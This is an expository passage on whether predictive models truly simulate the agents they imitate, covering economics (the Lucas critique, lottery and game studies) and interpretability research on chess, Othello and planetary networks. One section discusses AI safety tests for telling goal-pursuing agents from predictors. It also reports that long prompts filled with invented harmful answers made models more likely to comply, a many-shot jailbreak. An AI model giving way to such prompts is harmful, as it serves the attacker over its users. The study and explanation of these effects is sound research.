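In the last row both prices are new, but the surrogate makes no mistakes because the ratio between them hasn't changed. Halving only the fine wouldn't expose the surrogate either if the company inspected 10% of trips on every line. The traveller also has to know about the change for it to expose the surrogate. If the company halves the fine without telling anyone, she keeps her old threshold and the surrogate is right, while a simulation that receives the new fine as input will be wrong.

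### Good forecasts under the old policy

Lucas wrote about the models that governments used to forecast whole economies. These models calculated the next quarter from the current one, the government's policy and fixed numbers estimated from past data. The numbers summarized how people spend, invest and set prices. But people base those decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the numbers.

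One of his examples concerns inflation. A seller sees the price of her own goods rise, but can't tell whether customers want more of them or all prices are rising. Only the first is a reason to produce more. In Lucas's model, sellers on average produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

output above trend = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so people expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who fits a line to these years will find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point more output. The line implies that a government could keep output 2% above trend by holding inflation at 6%. But once sellers know about that policy, they expect 6%, the difference in the brackets is zero, and output returns to trend.

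The number b can change too, because it depends on how much of the movement in a seller's price usually comes from demand for her own goods. If inflation becomes more erratic, she can infer less about that demand from a price rise, so she responds less. By Lucas's formula, b halves if the variance of the general price level rises from one to three times the variance of relative prices.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead. He noted that forecasters adjusted their equations whenever recent errors all went the same way, which kept the forecasts accurate even as the underlying numbers drifted. A predictor that is given an agent's latest choices can adjust in the same way. Given a few trips on which the traveller went without a ticket, the tram surrogate could raise its threshold to 6% without representing the fine. Centaur's predictions improve a lot when it is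 given people's earlier choices, so a test of new incentives should score the first choices after the change separately.

### Lotteries in 44 groups

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) measured how well predictors carry over to new people and new payoffs, using data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Participants stated their *certainty equivalent* for lotteries with two possible prizes, which is the sure amount they considered as good as the lottery. For example, someone who values a coin toss for 10 dollars at 4 dollars has a certainty equivalent of 4 dollars.

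The researchers compared two economic theories with two flexible learning algorithms that contain no theory of what people want. In expected utility theory, a person weights the value of each prize by its probability, and each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. In cumulative prospect theory, people may also distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The first algorithm, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries into groups and makes one prediction per group. The second, kernel regression, predicts mainly from similar lotteries.

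Within a single group of participants, the algorithms did slightly better. Both algorithms had lower errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but prospect theory's error was on average only 1.06 times the random forest's.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. They divided its error on the new group by the lowest error of any method fitted directly to that group, so a score near 1 means the method predicted almost as well as the best of those fitted directly.

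| Method | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

The random forest transferred just as well in the best cases, but its bad cases were much worse.

Both the people and the lotteries differed between groups, so either could have caused this. One of the papers had tested people in 30 countries, nearly all on the same 27 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues used only those 30 groups, the ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable across methods, although a small gap remained on the scale used in the table. The algorithms seem to transfer to new people about as well as the theories do, but less well to new payoffs.

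In a simplified example from the paper, the only training lottery is an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing, and people value it at 3 dollars. Expected utility theory can fit this by giving z dollars a utility of z^0.576, since 0.5 × 10^0.576 = 3^0.576. A decision tree can fit it by predicting 3 dollars for every lottery. If a new group values the same lottery at 4 dollars, both methods are wrong by a dollar. But if a new lottery pays 20 dollars with probability 0.1 and 10 dollars otherwise, and people value it at 11 dollars, expected utility theory predicts about 10.9 dollars (Andrews and colleagues give 10.8). The tree still predicts 3 dollars, which is less than the smallest prize.

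Three of the groups in the real data had a problem that resembles the tram problem. Their prizes were the same in every lottery and only the probabilities varied, just as the fine was always 100 euros. According to a simple rule that Andrews and colleagues fitted to their results, the random forest's error is 5.47 times prospect theory's when the training data come from one of those three groups, and 1.43 times otherwise.

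This is good evidence that it helps to represent how choices depend on payoffs. It is much weaker evidence about the steps people take, since hardly anyone values a lottery by raising dollars to the power 0.576. The theories transfer well because they apply the same few numbers to every lottery, whether or not those numbers describe anything in a person's head. The advantage also shrank when the methods were trained on three groups instead of one. Data from 44 groups are enough to forecast performance on another group of the same sort, but Andrews and colleagues warn that data from before and after a policy change probably violate the assumptions behind that forecast.

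### More data and noisier people

If narrow training data causes the trouble, broader data might fix it. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced choices13k, a dataset of choices between gambles in more than 13,000 problems. Neural networks trained on it predicted new choices from the same dataset very well. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Thomas, Straub and colleagues tested whether these networks could also predict choices collected elsewhere.

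The choices13k data came from paid workers online. For comparison, Thomas and colleagues used an older set of 150 problems that 446 people answered in university laboratories. They also tested BEAST, an explicit model in which people respond mainly to the average payoff of each gamble and to the chance of regretting their choice. The table gives squared errors, multiplied by 100, in the predicted share of people choosing each gamble on problems left out of training.

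| Predictor | Fitted to | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | laboratory | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network first trained to copy BEAST | laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| The same network with added noise | laboratory, noise fitted online | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Network | online | 1.94 | 1.30 |

Every predictor did worse on the other collection. BEAST did nearly as badly as the network trained on the same laboratory data, so having an explicit theory helped little here.

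The online workers were less consistent. When one gamble was clearly better, giving at least as good a chance of reaching every possible amount, laboratory participants nearly always chose it, but the share of online workers who did was often much lower. Thomas and colleagues could explain more than half of this gap by assuming that 27.6% of the online workers guessed and that the rest chose less decisively than people in the laboratory. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, this adjustment lowers the prediction to about 76%.

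If a researcher tests a predictor by raising the stakes and also moves the experiment online, the error distribution changes along with the incentives. The predictor might then fail even if it represents the payoffs perfectly.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of an open contest that compared theories with learning algorithms on equal terms. Teams could train on 210 choice problems and had to predict behaviour in 60 unpublished ones. The winner fed BEAST's predictions, and features based on its assumptions, into a learning algorithm. A model based on BEAST alone came second and did not do significantly worse. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th of 20.

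One poor entry doesn't show that all theory-free methods would fail, and the new problems came from the same family as the old ones. The choice of theory also mattered. On problems where people got no feedback, BEAST predicted the next person's choice as well as the average choice of about 15 other people did. The best version of prospect theory predicted it only as well as the average of about seven.

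Plonsky and colleagues later reported that the winning design beat deep learning models on large datasets and generalized well across experiments. The journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), argues that building on theory can help even when there is plenty of data and the theory does poorly on its own.

### Language models in games nobody had played

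A language model can read the rules of a new game, so it doesn't need a formula for each one. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) asked how to instruct such a model to predict how people will play games for which no human data exist.

In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. Suppose people with 20 dollars offer between 6 and 9. A language model could produce the same offers if told to pick a random number between 6 and 9. It might also produce them if told "you are self-interested but fair." Testing on held-out 20-dollar offers won't separate the two instructions, since both fit any part of the data. But in a game with only 5 dollars, the first instruction makes no sense, while the second still gives a usable answer.

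Manning and Horton ran their experiments on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They started from a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, with a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. A player who ignores the other requests 20, a player who expects the other to request 20 requests 19, and a player who expects 19 requests 18. The researchers wrote instructions that described different amounts of this reasoning and chose the mixture of instructions that best matched fewer than 200 human answers. They then tested that mixture on variants of the game.

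When the instructions had no relevant theory behind them, such as telling the model to play a historical figure or a personality type, its answers sometimes matched people's in one variant but failed to in others. In four new games with smaller numbers, the mixture based on reasoning had 53% to 73% less prediction error than GPT-4o without special instructions.

For the main test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 games by varying features such as the available choices, the bonus and the way players received money. Some games rewarded cooperation, and in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one each. They had fixed the mixture of instructions months earlier.

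| Compared with | Probability given to people's actual choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 times as much |
| A model in which people reason a few steps about each other | 1.48 times as much |
| Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by switching alone | 1.38 times as much |

A ratio of 1.54 on every choice would lower the negative log-likelihood by 0.43, a large improvement. Because the sample was random, the average should hold across the family of games, though not for games outside it. With about three people per game, the test can't show whether the model gets the spread of answers right in any single game. It also covers only people's first attempt, before they learn from the results.

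These results are evidence against a surrogate that only repeats old numbers. They don't show that GPT-4o reasons through the steps in its instructions, because it may also have learned from its training text how people tend to answer such questions. The model in which people reason a few steps about each other contains similar steps but did worse, so something besides those steps must be helping GPT-4o.

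Broad training can also work without a starting theory. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025), a neural network trained on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 generated games predicted people's decisions better than the leading theories did. This fits the lottery results, where the flexible methods did worst when their training data left out the payoffs that later mattered.

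A model can match people's overall behaviour and still respond differently to individual outcomes. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) examined tasks in which players learn the payoffs by trying the options. Language models chose each option about as often as people did, but they reacted far more to the latest outcome.

A model can match a person's overall choice rate under one set of incentives and diverge from it under another. Suppose a risky option pays off 20% of the time, and a person picks it on 40% of trials regardless of the previous outcome. A model that picks it 80% of the time after it pays off and 30% after it doesn't also reaches 40% overall, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the option starts to pay off half the time, the model's rate immediately rises to 55%, while the person's stays at 40% until she notices the change.

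### A fine that made parents later

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini report a case in which the obvious theory got the direction of people's response wrong, which the explicit theories discussed so far had at least got right. Parents at a group of day-care centres in Israel sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. According to an earlier draft of the paper, Gneezy and Rustichini recorded lateness for four weeks and then introduced a fine for the next twelve. The number of late parents rose significantly and did not fall when they removed the fine.

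According to Gneezy and Rustichini, a penalty can change what people know about their situation. Before the fine, parents couldn't be sure how seriously the centre took lateness or what might happen if they kept arriving late. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, summarizes the popular reading of the result, that the fine worked like a price and let parents buy the teacher's extra time.

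Suppose a parent would pay up to 10 euros to stay longer at work, but making the teacher wait feels as bad to her as losing 15 euros, so she picks up her child on time. If a 3-euro fine for lateness is introduced, a forecaster who knows this will add it to the 15, get 18, and predict that she will be even more careful. But if the fine makes lateness feel like an ordinary purchase, and her reluctance drops to 2 euros, being late feels like losing only 5 euros and she comes late. If her reluctance doesn't recover when the fine ends, that total falls to 2 and she still comes late. A surrogate that ignored the fine and predicted no change would also have been wrong, but by less than the forecaster who predicted an improvement.

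The Israeli result may not hold for every fine. When a French city fined late parents, the outcome after a year was the opposite. The city had involved parents in planning the fine, justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, and based the amount on the length of the delay and the family's income. A predictor of parents' behavior would have to account for all of this, because their response doesn't depend only on the amount of the fine.

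In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested Lucas's critique using American data from 1966 to 1997. They compared equations in which people look ahead with equations that only extrapolate from the past. The extrapolating equations fitted the data far better, and some of the forward-looking ones may have been less stable when the central bank changed its policy.

Estrella and Fuhrer point out that a model of people's motives can be wrong about what they want, what limits them or how they form expectations. An equation that extrapolates may stay accurate under a new policy because the change was small, or because people themselves extrapolate. If people do extrapolate, the equation that looks like a surrogate is closer to a faithful simulation than a model that assumes careful planning.

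### Inferring the goal behind the actions

When the fine changes, the tram traveller may act differently, but her goal is still to spend as little as possible. A predictor that has learned this goal can predict what she will do at any fine, while one that has copied her actions can only repeat them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this argument in a 2000 paper on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. They thought a goal usually describes a task more briefly than a list of actions does, and carries over better to new situations.

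However, the same actions can fit several goals. Imagine a second traveller who doesn't care about the fine but hates being caught, which is always as bad for her as losing 100 euros. While the fine is 100 euros, she buys the same tickets as the first traveller. When it drops to 50, her threshold stays at 3%. The rule "buys above 3%" still predicts her perfectly, but a predictor based on a wish to save money is wrong when the chance of being caught is between 3% and 6%.

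Changing the fine distinguishes these two travellers, but it can't reveal every difference. A third traveller believes that inspections are twice as likely as they really are, but weighs a fine at only half its amount. The two effects cancel, so she behaves like the first traveller at every possible fine. If the company publishes the true inspection rates, she will correct her belief, and her threshold at a fine of 100 euros will rise to 6%. The tester has to give her new information about inspections to detect this difference, because no change to what she pays will reveal it.

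In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't reliably pick out the right one. Bellot and colleagues proved that even when an agent pursues a known goal perfectly, its past behaviour can leave open what it will choose in a new situation.

A model can also infer the right goal without simulating the agent. The first traveller might never calculate which option is cheaper, and just buy tickets more often after she hears friends complain about fines. A predictor that calculates her cheapest option would match her after most changes in the fine without reproducing how she decides. It would miss her mistakes, though, because relying on friends' complaints would sometimes make her slow to notice that a fine has changed.

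### Does the model pursue a goal of its own?

For AI systems, we can also ask whether a model pursues a goal itself or only predicts what someone with that goal would do. In 2023 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger discussed ways to tell an agent from a predictor, including a test he credited to Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez. In the test, a model receives a prompt full of examples in which it behaved badly. An agent that wants to do well should ignore its bad record and do well now, whereas a predictor should conclude that it is predicting someone who behaves badly and continue in the same way.

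Suppose a company trains a model to book cheap travel. A tester shows it 20 earlier bookings in which it skipped a 3-euro ticket although the expected fine was 10 euros, then asks it to make another booking on the same terms. A model that aims to save money should buy the ticket, while one that predicts the next entry in the record should skip it.

A reply in the same discussion suggested looking at how easily examples can restrain a model. Suppose local changes to a program can safely make it faster, but changes across the whole program might break its safety features. A predictor that has seen only local changes should keep making local ones. A model trained to pursue speed as its own goal would be harder to restrain this way, because the larger changes would make the program faster still.

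In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that long prompts filled with invented examples of a model giving harmful answers made the models of that time more likely to give such answers, and that more examples had a stronger effect. A predictor would be expected to do this. But developers also train models to follow users' examples, so a model that aims to please might copy the bad bookings because it thinks the user wants more of them. The tester could add a note that the earlier bookings were mistakes. An agent would then have less reason to copy them, but a predictor might also predict a better booking after such a note, and then both would again give the same answer.

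## Can retraining or a look inside the model settle what new problems cannot?

No new problem can expose the surrogate that corrects every column, even though it works out the correct answer along the way and the pupil never does. A tester with access to the predictor could look for that hidden answer by training the predictor a little more, or by changing its internal states and recording the effect on its output.

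### Extending a little new data

Suppose the tester trains the predictor further on ten problems labeled with the *correct* answers. A network that works like the surrogate already computes those answers, so it may only need to drop its correction. One that works like the pupil would have to learn borrowing from ten examples, which probably isn't enough. If the predictor then gets new problems right, it very likely could already subtract before the extra training. Jiao and colleagues used similar reasoning when they retrained the last layer of the chess predictor Maia-2.

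In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of reasoning into a general test, the *inductive bias probe*. A learning method's inductive bias is how it tends to extend a few examples to new cases. The tester starts with a hypothesis about the *state*, the information about the past that determines what can happen next. In the board game Othello, the state is the board position, which players can often reach by making the same moves in a different order.

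One of their simpler examples is a walker on a line of five squares, who starts on the first square and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The state is the square she is on. "Right, right, left" and "right" both leave her on the second square. The researchers trained networks to predict the next move in random walks, then ran the probe:

1. Give each square a label, 0 or 1, at random.
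2. Choose 100 walks and label each one according to the square where it ends.
3. Train a copy of the network further on these 100 examples (*fine-tuning*).
4. Record the labels it predicts for other walks.
5. Start again with new random labels, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe compares each copy's predictions on pairs of walks instead of measuring their accuracy. If a network organizes walks by square, two walks that end on the same square should get the same prediction from each copy, and two that end on different squares should often get different ones. The probe needs a score for each, because a network that always predicted the label 1 would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. "From scratch" means a network with no training before the 100 examples.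 An LSTM is an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time.

| Network and task | Same state, from scratch | Same state, after learning to predict moves | Different states, from scratch | Different states, after learning to predict moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five squares | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, five squares | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
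| LSTM, Othello | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Before the probe, the networks' top predictions were always legal moves on the line and were legal about 90% of the time in Othello. Yet training on 20 million Othello games did not make the transformer more likely to group sequences that lead to the same board, and it made the transformer more likely to confuse different boards.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together states with the same legal moves. On the line, the three middle squares all allow the same moves. In Othello, two different boards can also allow the same moves, and the networks confused such boards more often than boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board still had the right legal moves.

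The Othello scores come only from ten-move openings that all lead to one board, and the shorter sequences within them. The researchers chose this narrow set so that a network couldn't score well just by detecting that two sequences contain the same moves. Still, networks that scored better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as predicting which player has more pieces.

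### Kepler's planets and Newton's

The main experiment in the same paper concerns planets. The researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the next positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then tested whether it would extend new data in the way Newton's law of gravitation requires:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravitation is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning the network to predict forces, the researchers used a program to find a formula that matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program returned five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison method that received the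 true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law each time.

Vafa and colleagues included two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, enough to determine the effect of the masses. They did this because a small planet's mass hardly affects its path, so positions alone might not be enough for any network to work out the force. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses. The formulas still made no physical sense.

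The result shows that the network didn't easily learn to calculate forces, but it may still have simulated the source of its data. Although the planets obey Newton's laws, the program that generated their paths solved Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time without using forces. A network that fitted ellipses would therefore simulate the program more faithfully than one that calculated forces, but a tester who looked only for forces would count the ellipses against it.

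In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer can do either, depending on how many past positions it receives. They first criticized how the earlier network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, initially random. The network therefore had to learn which bins were close together, and Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. They argue that a network with such imprecise positions can't calculate distances reliably, let alone forces.

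They gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then tested whether a linear formula could recover certain quantities from the networks' internal activity, scoring 1 for perfect recovery.

| Past positions the network receives | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

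Two positions are enough because, over a short time step, a planet's next position depends on them in a simple way:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network that receives 100 past positions can fit a curve through them, but one that receives only two has to account for the sun's pull in some other way. The networks with more past positions also made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the more accurate predictor would therefore favour the network that fits an ellipse, even if the target calculated forces.

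But the 0.999 score for forces is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same equation can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a linear combination of the previous, current and next positions. However a network predicts the next position, a linear formula can then approximately recover the force, as long as the network still holds the two positions it received. The score shows that the force can be recovered from the network, but not that the network calculated it first and used it to make the prediction.

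Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would generalize better to situations outside its training data, but they didn't test this. A test could give the planet a sudden push halfway through its recorded path. A network that uses forces should predict the new path correctly as soon as it has two positions from it, while a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions should make errors until the positions from before the push have dropped out of its input.

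### Does retraining reveal or alter?

Fine-tuning changes a network, so it may damage what the tester wants to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) claims that invasive adaptation of physics models corrupts the physics inside them. This could happen when a new output layer starts with random values, as it usually does, and training passes its large early errors back through every earlier layer. In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning a whole image network could make it do worse on unfamiliar images than training only its last layer.

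Fine-tuning can also add something new. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a language model trained on examples about a single subject picks up a constant bias towards that subject. The researchers suspect overfitting, because when every example shares a subject, the model can lower its error by always representing it.

These problems make the probe's failures harder to interpret than its successes. A hundred arbitrary labels contain little information about which other walks end on the same square, so if a network groups walks by square much better than one trained from scratch, the grouping probably came from its earlier training. A network that fails may never have represented the state, may have lost it during fine-tuning, or may have found another feature that fitted the 100 examples. The difference doesn't matter to Vafa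 and colleagues, because they treat the network as a method of learning, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how the original network made its predictions.

Othello shows that the two questions can have different answers. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a different network on Othello moves and found they could read the board from its internal activity. They then edited that activity as if a piece had changed colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. So a network can use the board to predict moves, even though similar networks in the later probe made little use of it when they learned something else.

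### Swapping one internal state

Li and colleagues' experiment is an *intervention*. The tester changes a state inside the network while it works on a problem and checks whether the output changes as the proposed procedure requires. An intervention can distinguish predictors that give the same answer to every problem.

On 524 − 187, the pupil and the surrogate that corrects every column both answer 463. The surrogate does this by adding a correction of 126 to the correct answer, 337. Suppose a tester suspects that a group of neurons in a network stores the 337. She runs the network on 524 − 113, where the pupil's answer, 411, is correct. She then copies the activity of those neurons into the run on 524 − 187 and lets the network finish.

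If the neurons store the correct answer, the network adds its correction of 126 to 411 and outputs 537. If they store the digits that the pupil gets in the three columns, it outputs 411. Nobody following the pupil's procedure would answer 537 to either problem, so an output of 537 would be strong evidence of a surrogate, even though the network's ordinary answers always match the pupil's.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used this method on Leela, the chess program that Shoresh and Loewenstein paired with Maia. They studied only Leela's move-choosing network, without the search that normally accompanies it. An earlier version of Leela had produced the training data by searching, so the network's target agent was a program that looks ahead. They asked whether the network also looks ahead or just picks moves that resemble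 good ones.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. If it looks ahead, the numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the *first* move, even though nothing happens on h4 until two half-moves later.

The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. They changed each board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the solution no longer worked but the weaker version's choice hardly changed. They ran the network on both boards and copied the numbers for one square at one layer from the run on the altered board into the run on the original.

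Copying the numbers for the square of the third half-move (h4 in the example) lowered the network's preference for the right first move by an average amount that would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. At the same layer, the most influential of the other squares had less than a third of that effect on the scale the researchers used. (They left out the square of the first move and the altered square itself, which matter for obvious reasons.)

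They also found a connection that passes information from the square of the third half-move back to the square of the first. They cut it by setting one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Using a simple formula, they could also read the third half-move from the network's activity 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random values.

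Together these results are good evidence that the network considers later moves in these positions. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and most of them start with a sacrifice. They followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network considers several lines and uses information from up to seven moves ahead, but that this depends heavily on the position.

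Whether this makes the network a faithful simulation of the search depends on the level of detail. At a coarse level, both compute the consequences of a move before choosing it. But the network has only 15 layers, so it can't be repeating the search position by position.

### Right inside, wrong outside

Even when a network contains the right kind of process, it may not use the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move Leela's chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle or late layer, but the full network played a different move. The paper collects 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", and nearly half of their solutions end in checkmate.

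With 15 layers, a network might sometimes find the right move by luck. So Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The network represented the later moves, and those representations influenced how much probability it gave to the solution.

The last layers seem to favour safe play. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered the network's activity away from the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of these puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had missed and miss 129 it had solved, so the caution sometimes helps.

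The researchers also ran the kind of search that produced the training data. On the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of that search went to the winning move. So the network looks ahead, as the agent it learned from does, but still gives a different answer. Such positions probably never came up in training, where a preference for safety would usually have been sensible. A tester who knew only that the network looks ahead would have expected it to solve these puzzles, and only running it on them shows that it doesn't.

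### Too many explanations

An intervention can also support more than one account of how a network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

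The network had two layers of three neurons between input and output, small enough for an almost exhaustive search. The researchers found 85 parts that could perform the whole task alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started from two candidate procedures and looked for neurons whose activity matched the steps. They found 159 matches that passed every intervention perfectly, including some for each procedure.

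Larger networks made the problem worse. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest interpretation didn't single one out either.

This is a serious warning about any claim to have found *the* procedure inside a network, but it may exaggerate the difficulty for richer tasks. Two inputs, each 0 or 1, allow only four problems, so few tests could expose a wrong account. In the subtraction example, an account must predict a particular number for every swap between two problems, and there are hundreds of thousands of problems. The number of interpretations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several tasks at once, up to four. They accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but say that anyone who claims the problem disappears at larger scales would have to show why.

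A tester also doesn't always need to narrow the accounts down to one. If every account consistent with the interventions includes a state for the correct answer, 337, then the network is a surrogate, and it hardly matters which neurons hold that state. If only some of the accounts include it, the interventions so far haven't settled whether the network is a surrogate.

### When the explanation is a surrogate

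Researchers usually simplify a network before they try to explain it, and the simplified version can fail on new problems just as a surrogate does. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The network had to predict which type of bracket closes next, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open.

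To find it, the network compares lists of numbers for the different positions in the sequence. Researchers often simplify these lists by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the full one on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the full network remained almost perfect but the simplified one often disagreed with it, so anyone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated the network.

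A different simplification, which let the network use only the position that scored highest in the comparison, had the opposite problem. It matched the full network on familiar and new arrangements but did slightly better on brackets nested more than ten deep. As an explanation, it therefore left out some of the network's errors, which a predictor of that network would need to capture.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained to complete Java code. The simplified versions matched the full networks less well on code in other programming languages. The gap was largest for tasks that require precise steps, such as copying a name from earlier in the program. Deeper nesting in Java code made no noticeable difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

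These failures occur partly because a feature can matter a great deal without causing much variation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. With only two directions kept, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until at least four were kept. The easy features may be enough for familiar problems, so the loss doesn't show there.

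An account of the network's internal steps therefore needs its own test on new problems. The tester should use the account to predict what the network will do on them, including its mistakes, and then run the network to check. An account that covers only familiar problems can't support a claim about the steps the network takes on new ones.

Even a correct account of the network doesn't show how the pupil subtracts. To call the subtraction network a surrogate, the tester also needs evidence that the *pupil* doesn't work out 337 and then change it. Nobody can swap states in a child's head, but a teacher can cover the problem and reveal it one column at a time, from the right. If the pupil writes 3 before she has seen the tens column, she can't have started from 337.
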